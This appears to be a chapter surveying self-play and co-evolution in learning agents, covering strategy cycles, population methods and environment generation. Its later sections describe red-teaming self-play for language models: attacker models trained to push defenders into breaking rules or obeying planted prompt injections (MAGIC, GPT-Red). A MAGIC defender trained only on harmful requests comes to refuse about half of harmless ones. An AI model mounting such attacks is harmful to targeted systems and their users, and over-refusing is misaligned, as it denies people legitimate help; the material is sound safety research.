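Hill (2025), in *Co-Evolving Complexity*, applied a removal test to two sides trained by reinforcement learning. An attacker creates enemy units, choosing each one's lane, speed, strength and other features, and sends them down a ten-lane board towards four defenders. The defenders can move sideways, shoot, heal and use special abilities. They lose if a unit gets past them or any defender dies.

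Hill counted four tactics. The attacker could flank by creating units near both edges at almost the same time, or form a tandem by placing one unit directly behind another. The defenders could spread across different lanes or focus on the same one. Both sides trained together for 500 episodes, and Hill averaged the results of 100 runs. In two further experiments, only one side trained, for 500 episodes, against an opponent that always acted at random.

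| Tactic | Episodes with the tactic, both sides learning | Episodes with the tactic, random opponent | Uses per 100 steps, both sides learning | Uses per 100 steps, random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading | 92.6% | 13.2% | 4.3 | 0.09 |
| Focusing | 81.4% | 9.3% | 3.6 | 0.05 |
| Flanking | 94.0% | 13.7% | 5.8 | 1.3 |
| Tandem | 98.2% | 21.2% | 9.7 | 2.3 |

The last two columns divide Hill's average number of uses by the average episode length. This matters because an attacker facing random defenders won after about 14 steps, compared with 83 when both sides learned, and so had less time to use any tactic. Even per step, flanking and tandems were more than four times as common when both sides learned, and the difference was far larger for the defenders' tactics.

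Hill concludes that the sides need to adapt to each other. But a random opponent is both unskilled and unable to adapt, and either property could explain the result. Against defenders that barely resist, an attacker can win with almost any unit and has little reason to flank. A better test would be to freeze a trained opponent and train a new learner against it. The results with frozen parasites in Avida suggest that this would produce some of the behaviour, though perhaps less than an opponent that keeps adapting would.

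The defenders' results are more convincing evidence than the attacker's. The attacker may have learned less against random defenders partly because its episodes were short, which gave it fewer steps of practice in 500 episodes. The defenders' episodes against a random attacker were long, averaging 216 steps by the end of training, yet the defenders rarely spread out or focused.

Hill also describes a sequence in which flanking leads to spreading, spreading to tandems, and tandems to focusing. This is plausible, but the reported frequencies come from the end of training, so they don't establish the order. The existing experiment shows that the tactics depend on a capable opponent, but it doesn't show that any of them depends on another. To test the last link, Hill could prevent the attacker from placing units in tandem and see whether the defenders still learned to focus.

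### What carries over to trained networks

Most modern neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the result and then adjusts all the weights together. Hill's agents learned this way. Avida programs and phage change through random mutations, which spread or disappear according to how well their carriers reproduce. POET's method falls somewhere between the two. At each step, it tried 512 random variations of a network's weights and shifted the weights towards the more successful ones. Wang and colleagues expected other learning algorithms to work too, but did not test them.

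The Avida and phage results only suggest what might happen in a gradient-trained network. Gradient descent can act on an improvement too small to affect whether a single organism survives, so a network might learn a complex behaviour without the stepping stones that evolution needs. But gradient descent gets little signal if a partly correct solution does no better than a guess.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark tested this with a task of that kind in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025). Their networks were given strings of 0s and 1s and had to classify the number of 1s in certain positions as odd or even. Changing any one of those digits reverses the answer, so a network that uses only 15 of 16 relevant digits does no better than chance.

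The experiment used four small tasks, each with its own four digits, and a combined task with all 16. Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the combined one, but none of the 40 trained without the small tasks did. Both groups had a limit of 2 billion examples, and the networks that succeeded usually needed fewer than 200 million. The small tasks let a network learn four odd-or-even answers and then combine them, instead of having to find all 16 digits at once.

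This is strong evidence of discovery dependence in networks trained by gradient descent, although Michaud and colleagues warn that the task is fairly contrived. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a similar, smaller case in which a network learned a four-digit task immediately after the two-digit tasks it could build on, and learned a comparison task much later. Cheng and colleagues found that only language models that started with both component skills did well on every test, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to artificial puzzles.

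Michaud and colleagues removed all four small tasks together, so their result doesn't show that any one of them was essential. If only one were missing, a network could learn the other three and would then have to find just four more digits. It could probably still learn the combined task. That would match the result in Avida, where EQU needed some simpler functions but no particular one.

To explain the order of levels in hide-and-seek, researchers would need to remove a single strategy from a contest between trained networks, and none of these experiments does that. A practical test would be to prevent seekers from moving the ramp in the smaller quadrant game and see whether hiders still take it inside before closing the doors. With the best method of choosing starting positions, every run of the ordinary game reached that defence, so a modest number of runs could be enough to detect a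 large effect. If hiders no longer took the ramp inside, the defence would depend on seekers being able to use it. If they still did, they would have some other reason to move it, and ramp defence would not need ramp use to come first.

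## When levels accumulate, cycle or stop

One strategy can depend on another without being better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is worth playing against rock, scissors against paper, and rock against scissors. Each has incentive dependence on the one before, yet a player that keeps switching to the counter is back at its first strategy after three switches. Whether counter-adaptation produces strategies that are better overall depends on the game and on the opponents a learner meets in training.

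### A learner that goes round in circles

Suppose a program plays rock in 50% of games, paper in 30% and scissors in 20%, and trains against a saved copy of itself. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Against that copy, paper averages 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per game, while rock averages −0.1 and scissors −0.2, so the program shifts towards paper. It then trains against a copy of the new version, and the process repeats. The table shows one possible sequence.

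| Version | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average score against the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% | – |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 30% | +0.07 |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 50% | +0.07 |
| 4 | 50% | 30% | 20% | +0.07 |

Every version beats the one before it, but version 4 is identical to version 1. Anyone who compared each version only with its predecessor would think the versions were steadily improving. Against an opponent that plays all three moves equally often, every version scores exactly 0.

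The program plays rock less in version 2 because rock does badly against the current opponent, and it has to return to rock later. That is easy when a strategy is a single move. When a strategy is a long series of movements, training against a new opponent can overwrite the network weights that produced it, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and the agent has to learn it again. Leibo and colleagues point out that once a new generation can no longer beat an old one, traits that disappeared long ago can become useful again. The agents may carry out a strategy differently each time, but they face the same challenges.

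Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of forgetting in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*. They simulated two wind turbines, one behind the other, and trained a controller to angle them to increase their combined power. A second agent, the adversary, falsified the sensor readings within set limits and was rewarded for reducing that power. In one version of the training, each new controller faced only the latest adversary. They then tested every controller against every adversary, and also with accurate sensors. Performance with accurate sensors fell to its lowest point in the fourth round of training and began to recover after the sixth, but the controller from the ninth round had again largely forgotten how to work with accurate readings.

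### Separating progress from cycling

Most games are neither a pure ranking nor a pure cycle. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that a two-player zero-sum game in which both players choose from the same strategies always splits into one part of each kind. Let φ(v, w) be the payoff of strategy v against strategy w, so that φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). The rating of v is its average payoff against all strategies:

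f(v) = average over w of φ(v, w).

The ranking part of the game is the difference in ratings, f(v) − f(w). The cyclic part is whatever remains:

c(v, w) = φ(v, w) − [f(v) − f(w)].

In the cyclic part, every strategy's average payoff is zero, so a gain against one opponent always comes with an equal loss against others.

As an example, add a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors. Call it dynamite, and let it beat each of the other three by 1.

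| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against dynamite | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Dynamite | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

Dynamite beats rock by 1, which is also the difference between their ratings, so the ranking part accounts for its whole advantage. Rock and paper have the same rating, so paper's win over rock comes entirely from the cyclic part. A learner that switches from rock to paper does better against rock but keeps the same rating, while one that switches from rock to dynamite does better against rock and also raises its rating.

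If dynamite is much harder to carry out than the other strategies, a learner may go round the cycle many times before finding it. The learner would then go a long time without progress before really improving, but its win rate against the latest opponent would look much the same in both periods.

A rating also depends on which strategies go into the average. If we remove dynamite and add a second copy of scissors, rock's rating becomes 0.25, paper's −0.25 and scissors' 0. Rock now looks like the best strategy, although the rules haven't changed. A trained agent's rating can rise in the same way if it beats a type of opponent that is common among the saved agents. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore favour measures of a whole population that don't change when someone adds a duplicate.

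Their result doesn't apply directly to hide-and-seek, because hiders and seekers have different strategies. It would apply to a match of two games if the players swapped roles between games. A strategy would then be a complete plan for both roles.

### Games shaped like spinning tops

Every strategy in a cycle beats one other member and loses to another, so a strategy that never loses or never wins can't belong to one. Cycles can therefore exist only between these extremes. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that many games people play are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents overall strength, and width represents how much cycling there is among strategies at about that level. The shape is widest in the middle, where players have many different weaknesses and the result depends heavily on who meets whom.

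Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In their proof, players use their early moves as a code while either of them could still win. If each player can send n bits this way, there can be 2ⁿ strategies that each announce a different label. The labels are arranged in a circle, and each strategy beats the one with the next label and deliberately loses to the one with the previous label. Nobody would want to play like this, and the proof establishes only that Go contains very long cycles, not that a learner is likely to get caught in one.

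The experiments are more relevant to training. Czarnecki and colleagues studied nine games, with about 1,000 agents for each, and found the spinning-top shape in them. Small populations cycled, while large ones improved steadily. A large population can include most of the styles that exist at a given strength, so a new agent that does well against all of them is probably stronger overall and not just a counter to one style.

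Some games, such as Colonel Blotto, don't have this shape. Each player divides a budget between several areas and wins an area by spending more there. With 10 coins and three areas, (5, 5, 0) beats (4, 3, 3), which beats (6, 2, 2), which beats (5, 5, 0). No division of the coins beats all the others, so the game has no narrow tip for players to climb towards.

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, objected that all of the 2020 evidence came from artificial players, which may not play as people do. They sampled from more than a billion human games on two chess websites, grouped the players into narrow rating bands, and counted cycles in which band A beat band B, B beat C, and C beat A. They found the most cycles between ratings of about 1300 and 1700 and fewer towards both ends, as the spinning-top account predicts. Many players get stuck in that range,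 and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that the variety of counter-strategies may be one reason.

Part of this pattern may come from the method. When the sample contained no games between two bands, Sanjaya and colleagues filled the gap with the result predicted from the players' ratings. They note that a table made up only of such predictions contains no cycles. Gaps are likely to be most common among very weak and very strong players, because there are fewer such players. In the middle, neighbouring bands are so evenly matched that chance could decide which one appears to beat the other. Both effects would make the middle look more cyclic than the ends, and the peak does fall where players are most numerous. Each band also combines many people with different styles, so the study provides little evidence about cycles between individual strategies.

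Sanjaya and colleagues also used their table to simulate learning with a limited memory. They started with a fixed number of the weakest strategies. At each step, they replaced the oldest strategy in the set with the weakest available one that beat the current set on average. The process settled when the set contained 50 or more strategies. They attribute this to the size of the groups within which strategies cycle, which was never much above 50. The exact threshold depends on how they divided the ratings, but the result agrees with what Czarnecki and colleagues found for artificial players.

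### Keeping old opponents in the game

The simplest remedy for cycling is to save checkpoints during training and draw each game's opponent from them. A learner that has moved on from rock then still meets opponents that play scissors, so training still rewards it for beating them. Leibo and colleagues report that successful self-play systems generally use as large and varied a set of older policies as possible. *MatrixWorld* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to earlier work by Nolfi and Floreano on simulated predators and prey, in which testing each new policy against all past ones reduced cycling and led to increasingly complex behaviour.

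Fictitious play is a more exact version of the idea. At each step, the learner finds the best response to the average of everything in the collection and adds it. Starting from rock, and changing move whenever two are tied, the sequence is rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, and so on. The newest strategy still cycles, but the collection as a whole approaches an equal mixture. After 99 entries, it contains 34 rocks, 32 papers and 33 scissors, and an opponent can gain almost nothing against a random draw from it.

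This takes many steps because fictitious play gives every old strategy equal weight, including ones that are no longer any use. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, can choose the weights more carefully. An "oracle" here is any training procedure that finds an approximate best response. The version that Balduzzi and colleagues call response to the Nash repeats four steps:

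1. Play every agent in the population against every other and record the average results in a table.
2. Work out a Nash equilibrium of that table, which gives each agent a probability.
3. Train a new agent against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new agent to the population and start again.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains only rock, the next agent learns paper. With rock and paper in the table, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so the next agent learns scissors. With all three, the equilibrium plays each with probability one-third. Nothing in ordinary rock-paper-scissors can beat that mixture, so the procedure stops after two additions instead of repeating the cycle. If the game also includes dynamite, the next agent can still learn it, because dynamite wins by 1 against the mixture.

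It can also stop too soon. An equilibrium mixture is safe, but it may do little to exploit a weak opponent. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of a game with an extra move that always forces a draw. Playing that move every time is an equilibrium, so once a population contains that strategy, training gives it no further incentive to explore the rest of the game. Their variant, rectified PSRO, trains each agent in the equilibrium only against those it already beats or draws with. In rock-paper-scissors, training rock against scissors makes it a more effective rock, whereas training it against paper would make it more like scissors and reduce the population's variety.

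Balduzzi and colleagues compared the methods on Colonel Blotto and on a similar game with continuous choices. Rectified PSRO did best across a wide range of training budgets. Response to the Nash and a form of fictitious play came next, at about the same level, and ordinary self-play came last. But this comparison used only the final agent from self-play. When the researchers kept all the agents that self-play had produced, it was still the worst in the continuous game but slightly outperformed the two middle methods in Blotto. In a game with so much cycling, much of the benefit seems to come from ending with a varied collection of agents, regardless of how they were trained.

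The comparison also leaves out the number of games needed to fill in the table. A population of 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, and each pair must play enough games to give a reliable average. Balduzzi and colleagues could ignore this because their populations were small.

AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that learned StarCraft II, dealt with the problem by giving agents different jobs. StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. An all-out early attack can beat an unprepared opponent and still be a poor strategy in general. AlphaStar's main agents had to do well against everyone, so they trained against current opponents and a growing library of checkpoints, which the developers called the league. Main exploiters trained only against the main agents to find their weaknesses, and did not have to be good all-round players. League exploiters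 looked for weaknesses across the whole league. Checkpoints of both kinds of exploiter joined the library, so the main agents had to learn to beat them and retain that ability.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues credit these separate pools of opponents with making AlphaStar robust to a wide range of strategies, and its performance rivalled that of champion players. An exploiter is useful because it targets the current agent and can expose a weakness that no earlier opponent found, whereas a library of past versions covers only weaknesses that training has already exposed.

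Training against old opponents doesn't always help. In the wind-farm study, Quick and colleagues also trained controllers against adversaries picked at random from all the earlier ones. These controllers did better with accurate sensors in almost every round, but the most robust controller came from the runs that used only the latest adversary. In its worst case, it produced 7.9% more power than turbines that simply faced the wind, while a controller trained with ordinary random sensor errors produced 39% less in its worst case.

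This isn't strong evidence against keeping old opponents. Quick and colleagues warn that another random seed would almost certainly give different results. They also chose the best controller from each method after testing them all, which reduces the harm from forgetting because they could use an earlier controller if a later one had forgotten something. Saving old versions of the learner can therefore provide some of the same benefit as saving old versions of its opponents.

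Not every forgotten strategy needs preserving. Leibo and colleagues note that the openings AlphaZero played most often at some intermediate points in its chess training had disappeared by the end, presumably because it had found better ones. A library keeps old strategies available as opponents while letting the learner stop using them.

### Why a sequence ends

A sequence that doesn't cycle may still stop because the environment allows nothing new. Sun and colleagues give the example of a chase in an environment without tools, where no amount of competition can produce tool use. The invented hide-and-seek game ended this way once the hiders had locked everything, because every option left to the seekers earned the same reward. In a real environment this ending is hard to recognise, because the agents may not have found the next affordance yet, as during the long wait for box surfing.

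A sequence can also end because one side gets too far ahead. The Elo system, which chess organisations use for ratings, gives a simple way to see why. It estimates the probability that v beats w as

P = 1/(1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))),

where f is each player's rating and α is a constant. A small improvement in v's rating raises P at a rate of αP(1 − P). Between equal players, P(1 − P) is 0.25. If one side wins 99% of the time, it is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, and at 99.9% it is about 250 times smaller. This holds for the losing side as well as the winning side. A real improvement then changes so few results that a learner can hardly detect it. Ordinary self-play avoids the difficulty in games such as chess because a copy of a player is always as strong as the player itself.

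Teams with different roles have no such protection. When Quick and colleagues trained a controller and an adversary at the same time, training appeared to settle with the adversary dominant. The shortage of useful reward may affect a dominant side too, since Hill's attacker learned few tactics against defenders that barely resisted.

Dawkins and Krebs also described a less drastic outcome, in which one side wins by reaching its best possible design first. Success rates alone may not reveal this, because they can also stay flat while both sides improve, as in hide-and-seek.

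The third way to run out of challenges is for the opponents to become too similar. If every opponent uses the same few strategies, a learner that beats those has nothing more to learn from them, even if the environment allows many other strategies. This can happen to stored populations, and it happens to language models that train by attacking one another. Larger libraries, exploiters and rectified PSRO all counter it by adding or preserving variety, but they can add only strategies that the existing game permits.

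### Letting the environment change too

If the game limits the sequence, another option is to generate new games. POET did this for its two-legged walkers by randomly altering obstacle courses. Later systems have trained an agent to design the tasks. Choosing that agent's reward is difficult, because it can produce impossible tasks if it is rewarded whenever the learner fails, and trivial tasks if it is rewarded whenever the learner succeeds.

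PAIRED, a method that Dennis and colleagues published in 2020, uses a second player to solve this problem. The designer's reward, called regret, is the second player's score on a task minus the learner's score. The designer earns nothing from an impossible task, because both players fail, or from a trivial one, because both succeed. It earns most from tasks that are possible but that the learner can't yet do. DeepMind's XLand, from 2021, applied a related principle on a much larger scale. It generated three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them, and filtered out tasks that were too easy or too hard for its agents at that point in training.

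*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced PAIRED's second player with a hint. A single language model acts as both designer and solver. As designer, it writes a small game as a working program, with a hint about how to solve it. As solver, it plays the game 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. The designer's regret is the average score with the hint minus the average score without it. In one generated game, the solver averaged 0 without the hint and 1 with it, which is the ideal case. In the main runs, the reward also included a larger component for games that the solver won about half the time.

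The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way and tested it on eight mathematics, science, programming and reasoning benchmarks not used in training.

| Source of training games | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 50.2 |
| 400 hand-built environments | 53.0 |
| Fixed set written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE without memory of earlier games | 53.2 |
| SPADE without outside documents | 53.5 |
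| SPADE | 58.3 |

The gain over the best fixed set was 5.3 points. Most of the improvement was on reasoning puzzles, while scores on competition mathematics rose by only about one point. Performance with the fixed set from GPT-5.5 rose until around step 175 of 400, then declined, as we would expect if the solver had learned most of what it could from those games. But that run also used a different designer and had no memory of earlier games, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation.

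The games changed during training, although the designer's instructions stayed the same. Among the physics games, the share that revealed the necessary formula at the start fell from 25% to 5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the change to the designer's training. The later games were harder, but that doesn't establish that the solver needed the easier ones first. Researchers could test this by training a new model on the late games alone, with the same total amount of practice.

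Variety depended heavily on material from outside the system. In the full version, the designer read a new document, such as part of a science textbook, before writing each game. Without these documents, it eventually produced the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. By one measure, the full version produced 68 effectively different games per 100, while the version without documents produced 4. A designer that learns alongside a solver can evidently run out of variety, as a population of opponents can.

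In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also generated games, but finished the collection before the learner started training. They began with noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. One language model wrote descriptions of new two-player games and another turned them into code. A third model then wrote its own version from the same description, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions ever produced different results. This gave 26 new games and, with changes to rules, board sizes and notation, 336 variants in total.

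A model with 4 billion parameters averaged 45.5 on 13 benchmarks before this training. Li and colleagues first trained it to imitate a larger, stronger model that had played the games against itself, which raised the average by 17 points to 62.5. Self-play, in which equals compete, then added only 2.4 points, bringing the average to 64.9. With another of the four models they tested, self-play added just 0.3 points.

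Training on a wider variety of games improved the results. With the same amount of imitation data, the three original games gave an average of 60.6 and the expanded set gave 62.5. When the researchers kept the number of recorded games constant and increased the number of game families from 4 to 23, the average rose from 59.1 to 63.5. By contrast, adding more recordings from the same 29 families made little difference after about the first 1,000. The benefit isn't universal, since one model, from the company Mistral, gained more from ordinary reasoning problems than from any of the games.

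Both studies measure general reasoning and don't count strategies, so they don't show whether generated games lead to longer behavioural stacks. They do suggest that agents can learn only a limited amount from a fixed set of games, and that adding different games can help more than playing the same ones for longer.

### Whether competition is enough

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that arms races between two opposed players produce only limited innovation. Their argument relies on the narrow tip of the spinning top, where players keep meeting the same few strategies and have nothing new to learn from. They see a similar limit in competition for scarce resources, which pushes agents to look for resources that others have overlooked but often leaves them unable to reach outcomes that require cooperation.

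Leibo and colleagues had already answered much of this in 2019, although Leibo is also an author of the later paper. They agree that self-play should approach an equilibrium when a game has few strategies, but they argue that in a game as large as Go or chess, it does seem able to keep producing new ideas. With two players, a fixed board and opposed interests, AlphaZero discovered ways of sacrificing pieces for long-term positional advantages that surprised human experts, and top players have since learned from its games.

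The two views are compatible. A finite game must eventually run out of new strategies, but reaching that point may take far more training than is practical. The narrow tip limits only players that get near it. Players of noughts and crosses get there after a few steps, whereas people had studied chess for centuries and AlphaZero still improved on their play. How soon an arms race stops producing anything new therefore depends mostly on the size of the game, and much less on whether its players have opposed interests.

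The pessimists have a stronger case if innovation means skills that are useful outside the game. AlphaZero's sacrifices are new ideas about chess, and more chess would not have taught it to use a ramp. SPADE's designer could in principle write any game that fits in a computer program, so the rules of a single game did not limit it. It still repeated one maze when it had no outside documents. That is only one experiment, but it suggests that an unlimited range of possible games is not enough if the agents have no source of variety beyond each other.

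## Self-play that starts from a pretrained language model

A pretrained language model starts self-play with knowledge from outside the game, because it has already learned to predict a vast amount of human writing, including descriptions of ramps, hiding places and tricks. It may therefore need fewer intermediate steps than OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which started with random weights.

Pretraining mainly changes p, the chance that an agent produces a useful behaviour in one try. A common way to train a language model is to have it attempt the same task several times and reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing. With 16 attempts per group, a behaviour that has a 1 in 10,000 chance appears in about one group in 600. If pretraining raises that chance to 1 in 10, the behaviour appears in about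 four groups in five. The reward for the behaviour still depends on what the opponents do, so pretraining should weaken discovery dependence but have little effect on incentive dependence.

### Hide-and-seek with written notes

In the hide-and-seek game in *AgentGarten*, one hider prepares the scene, and then one seeker searches it. Each agent sees only first-person images and acts by writing short Python programs that move it and handle objects. OpenAI's agents received object positions directly, so the newer agents have a harder task in this respect.

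The agents learn by keeping notes, while the model's weights stay the same. Each role has its own playbook, which starts empty and is made up of short files with one lesson in each. After every round of five games, each agent reviews its programs and what it saw, looks for mistakes and adds new files. It starts the next round with everything in the playbook.

In the one run the researchers recorded, hiders had built shelters by round 4, moving panels to block entrances. By round 10, seekers were carrying a ramp to a wall and climbing over it. Shelters therefore appeared within 20 games and ramp use within 50, compared with tens of millions of episodes in OpenAI's 2019 experiment. The researchers warn against treating these figures as a ratio of efficiency, because OpenAI's agents had to learn how objects behave from nothing, while a pretrained model already has general knowledge of objects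 and tools. In their abstract, however, they describe "just 4 rounds compared with millions" as a gain in learning efficiency.

The comparison is also uneven because the agents act in different ways. A single program can string many movements together, whereas OpenAI's agents chose forces at every time step. An agent that acts through programs therefore has fewer choices to get right in a row, even if it knows nothing about ramps.

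The plan seems to have been harder to carry out than to think of. One seeker jumped from a ramp and fell short of the wall, then moved the ramp closer and tried again. This fits Leibo and colleagues' distinction between choosing a strategy and learning to implement it. The seeker could have learned from pretraining that ramps help people get over walls, but it still had to find out where to put this one.

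Agents built shelters before they used ramps, as in 2019. But with only two milestones and one run, the same order would appear half the time if both orders were equally likely.

### What the model may have read

The agents may also have learned the order of strategies from pretraining rather than from the game. OpenAI's hide-and-seek result is well known, and the web text used for pretraining may well describe hiders building shelters and seekers responding with ramps.

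Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made a similar objection to an experiment by Ashery and colleagues with the "naming game", in which paired agents each choose a word and earn a reward if their choices match. Ashery and colleagues had found that groups of language models settled on a shared word without central coordination. Barrie and Törnberg replied that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome, which an observer could not distinguish from a real group process.

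The researchers who ran the naming game responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They accept that contamination could spoil some experiments but deny that it rules out studying emergent behaviour in groups of models. They also cite two further results, a collective bias and a critical-mass effect, that they attribute to interaction between agents.

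Their defence works better for conventions than for hide-and-seek. A model's training data may include the finding that groups in a naming game converge, but that finding doesn't determine which word a particular group will choose. Accounts of the hide-and-seek experiment, however, describe the strategies themselves.

Two details suggest that recall was not the whole explanation. The seekers took up to ten rounds to use a ramp successfully, so knowing the idea was not enough. A hider that remembered the full sequence would also have had reason to put the ramps out of reach from the first game, but the researchers describe none that did. The second detail is weak evidence, because a hider could remember the defence and still fail to carry it out.

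The same note-taking procedure also helped in four games that are unlikely to have a published solution. In one, two cars had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge, and their time fell from 71 seconds to 41 over four rounds. In another, an agent driving a wheel loader scored 30, 0, 30 and then 90.9 out of 100. Each figure comes from a single attempt, so part of the change may be luck. Agents don't compete with each other in any of the four games, so the results can't show whether notes alone would produce a sequence of counter-strategies.

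Researchers could separate recall from learning by changing the game so that the remembered strategy fails. For instance, ramps might slide away when an agent climbs them, while an unfamiliar object provides a way over the wall. Since a run takes about 50 games, researchers could repeat it many times and include runs in which hiders can't block the entrances. Such an experiment required far too much compute when each run took hundreds of millions of episodes.

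### Attackers that had to learn to attack

Most adversarial self-play with language models takes place in red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave. An attacker model writes messages meant to make a defender model break its rules, and both models learn from the results.

The reward has to train the defender to do more than refuse everything. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the attacker rewrites requests, some of which are harmful and some of which only look harmful. If all of them were harmful, a defender could get the full reward by refusing every message, and no attack would push it to learn anything else.

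*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) found that pretraining does not always make a behaviour easier to discover. When an ordinary instruction-following model was used as the attacker, it often refused to rewrite harmful requests, presumably because of its earlier safety training. An attacker that refuses has no successful attempts to learn from, regardless of what it knows from pretraining.

They solved this by first training the attacker on worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies. Then they trained the two models in turn, freezing one while the other learned. This resembles the iterated best response in the invented hide-and-seek game, except that each side only moves towards its best response.

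Wen and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other on 320 requests. The attackers improved in the early stages, but the defenders soon adapted. After that, the attackers had increasing difficulty finding more effective attacks, and the contest stabilised.

Wen and colleagues also saw attackers combine strategies that the worked examples had taught separately. They compare this with Yuan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. If the same thing happened here, the attackers could discover the combinations because they had already learned the separate strategies. But the evidence consists of individual examples, so we can't tell how often the attackers would have produced such combinations before training.

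They also trained defenders without an attacker and with an attacker that never changed.

| How the 7-billion-parameter defender was trained | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless lookalike requests it answered |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| No attacker, undisguised harmful requests only | 12.7% | 49.6% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Both sides learning | 19.8% | 96.8% |

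The defender trained only on harmful requests learned to refuse about half of the harmless ones too. *Chasing Moving Targets* mixes harmful and harmless requests to prevent this shortcut. The shortcut depends on the training incentive, since the model already knew how to answer harmless questions.

In these tests, the defender trained against the frozen attacker let through fewer of the disguised harmful requests than the self-play defender, whose attacker kept learning. However, the self-play defender answered more of the harmless requests.

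### The order of attacks in GPT-Red

OpenAI has run the largest published experiment of this kind. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent main models. The attacker's main task was prompt injection, planting text in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. The attacker could try a message on the defender, see what happened and revise it before submitting a final version, so some of the trial and error that other agents spread over many episodes could happen within a single episode.

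The team studied the training process in smaller experiments, where the attacker wrote one low-priority message in a conversation and earned a reward if the defender broke a higher-priority instruction. The attacker's success rate repeatedly dipped and recovered during training. Wallace and colleagues match the dips to moments when the defender learned to resist the current approach. The attacker then switched to a new one.

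Wallace and colleagues also found that simpler attacks appeared early, while some stronger and more complex ones emerged only later. We would expect this order from a behavioural stack, but they did not remove any level to test whether later ones depended on it. They judged complexity by reading the attacks, and do not report how often each kind appeared at each stage.

The order could reflect incentive dependence, discovery dependence or just that complex attacks are harder. With a pretrained model, it could also arise because the model first tries whatever it has read about most often. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and still began with simple, familiar attacks.

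Two experiments could narrow this down. In the first, the defender would never learn to resist simple attacks. If complex attacks then failed to appear, the likely reason would be that the attacker had no incentive to find them. In the second, a new attacker would face a frozen defender from late in training that already resists simple attacks. If the new attacker never succeeded, it would probably have needed easier wins to learn from. Wallace and colleagues mention that another research group independently found one of the complex attacks, so GPT-Red's training history is evidently not the only way to reach it.

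When the team tested saved attackers against saved defenders, later attackers were better at beating nearly all the defenders, including ones from much earlier in training. So the attackers were not simply cycling, because an attacker that had forgotten its old methods would probably have done worse against the old defenders.

What the attacker learned also depended on how many defenders it faced. In preliminary runs with a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This makes sense, because once one attack reliably beats the only opponent, finding a second earns no more reward. Against several defenders with different weaknesses, the attacker could earn more by working out each one's weakness. In one run, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried each attack that beat one defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed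 to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to individual defenders.

Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers did well mainly against that defender, did worse against unfamiliar ones and were more likely to repeat themselves. The team gives no figures for these results and doesn't say whether the complex attacks appeared. If it had, the experiment would have served as a partial removal test.

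A later comparison suggests how far pretraining alone can take an attacker. The team gave the same ten attack tasks, three times each, to GPT-Red and to GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's further training. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. Since GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights, its further training must account for the difference. A strong model's general knowledge was enough to find the easy attacks but not, in the time available, the hard ones.

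### Programs that must beat every earlier champion

Human text covers some games much less thoroughly than others. Core War is a programming contest from 1984 in which small programs, called warriors, share one computer memory and try to make each other crash. Its language, Redcode, is rare, so a language model's training data contains little of it. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) found that a warrior GPT-4.1 mini wrote at the first attempt beat only 1.7% of human-designed ones on average.

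The researchers used the model to write and modify warriors, and selected the better ones over many steps, without changing the model's weights. When they evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human designs, 96.3% of those designs lost to or drew with at least one warrior in the resulting set. But an average warrior from the set beat or drew with only 27.9% of the designs. Each had evolved to beat one opponent, much as a best response does.

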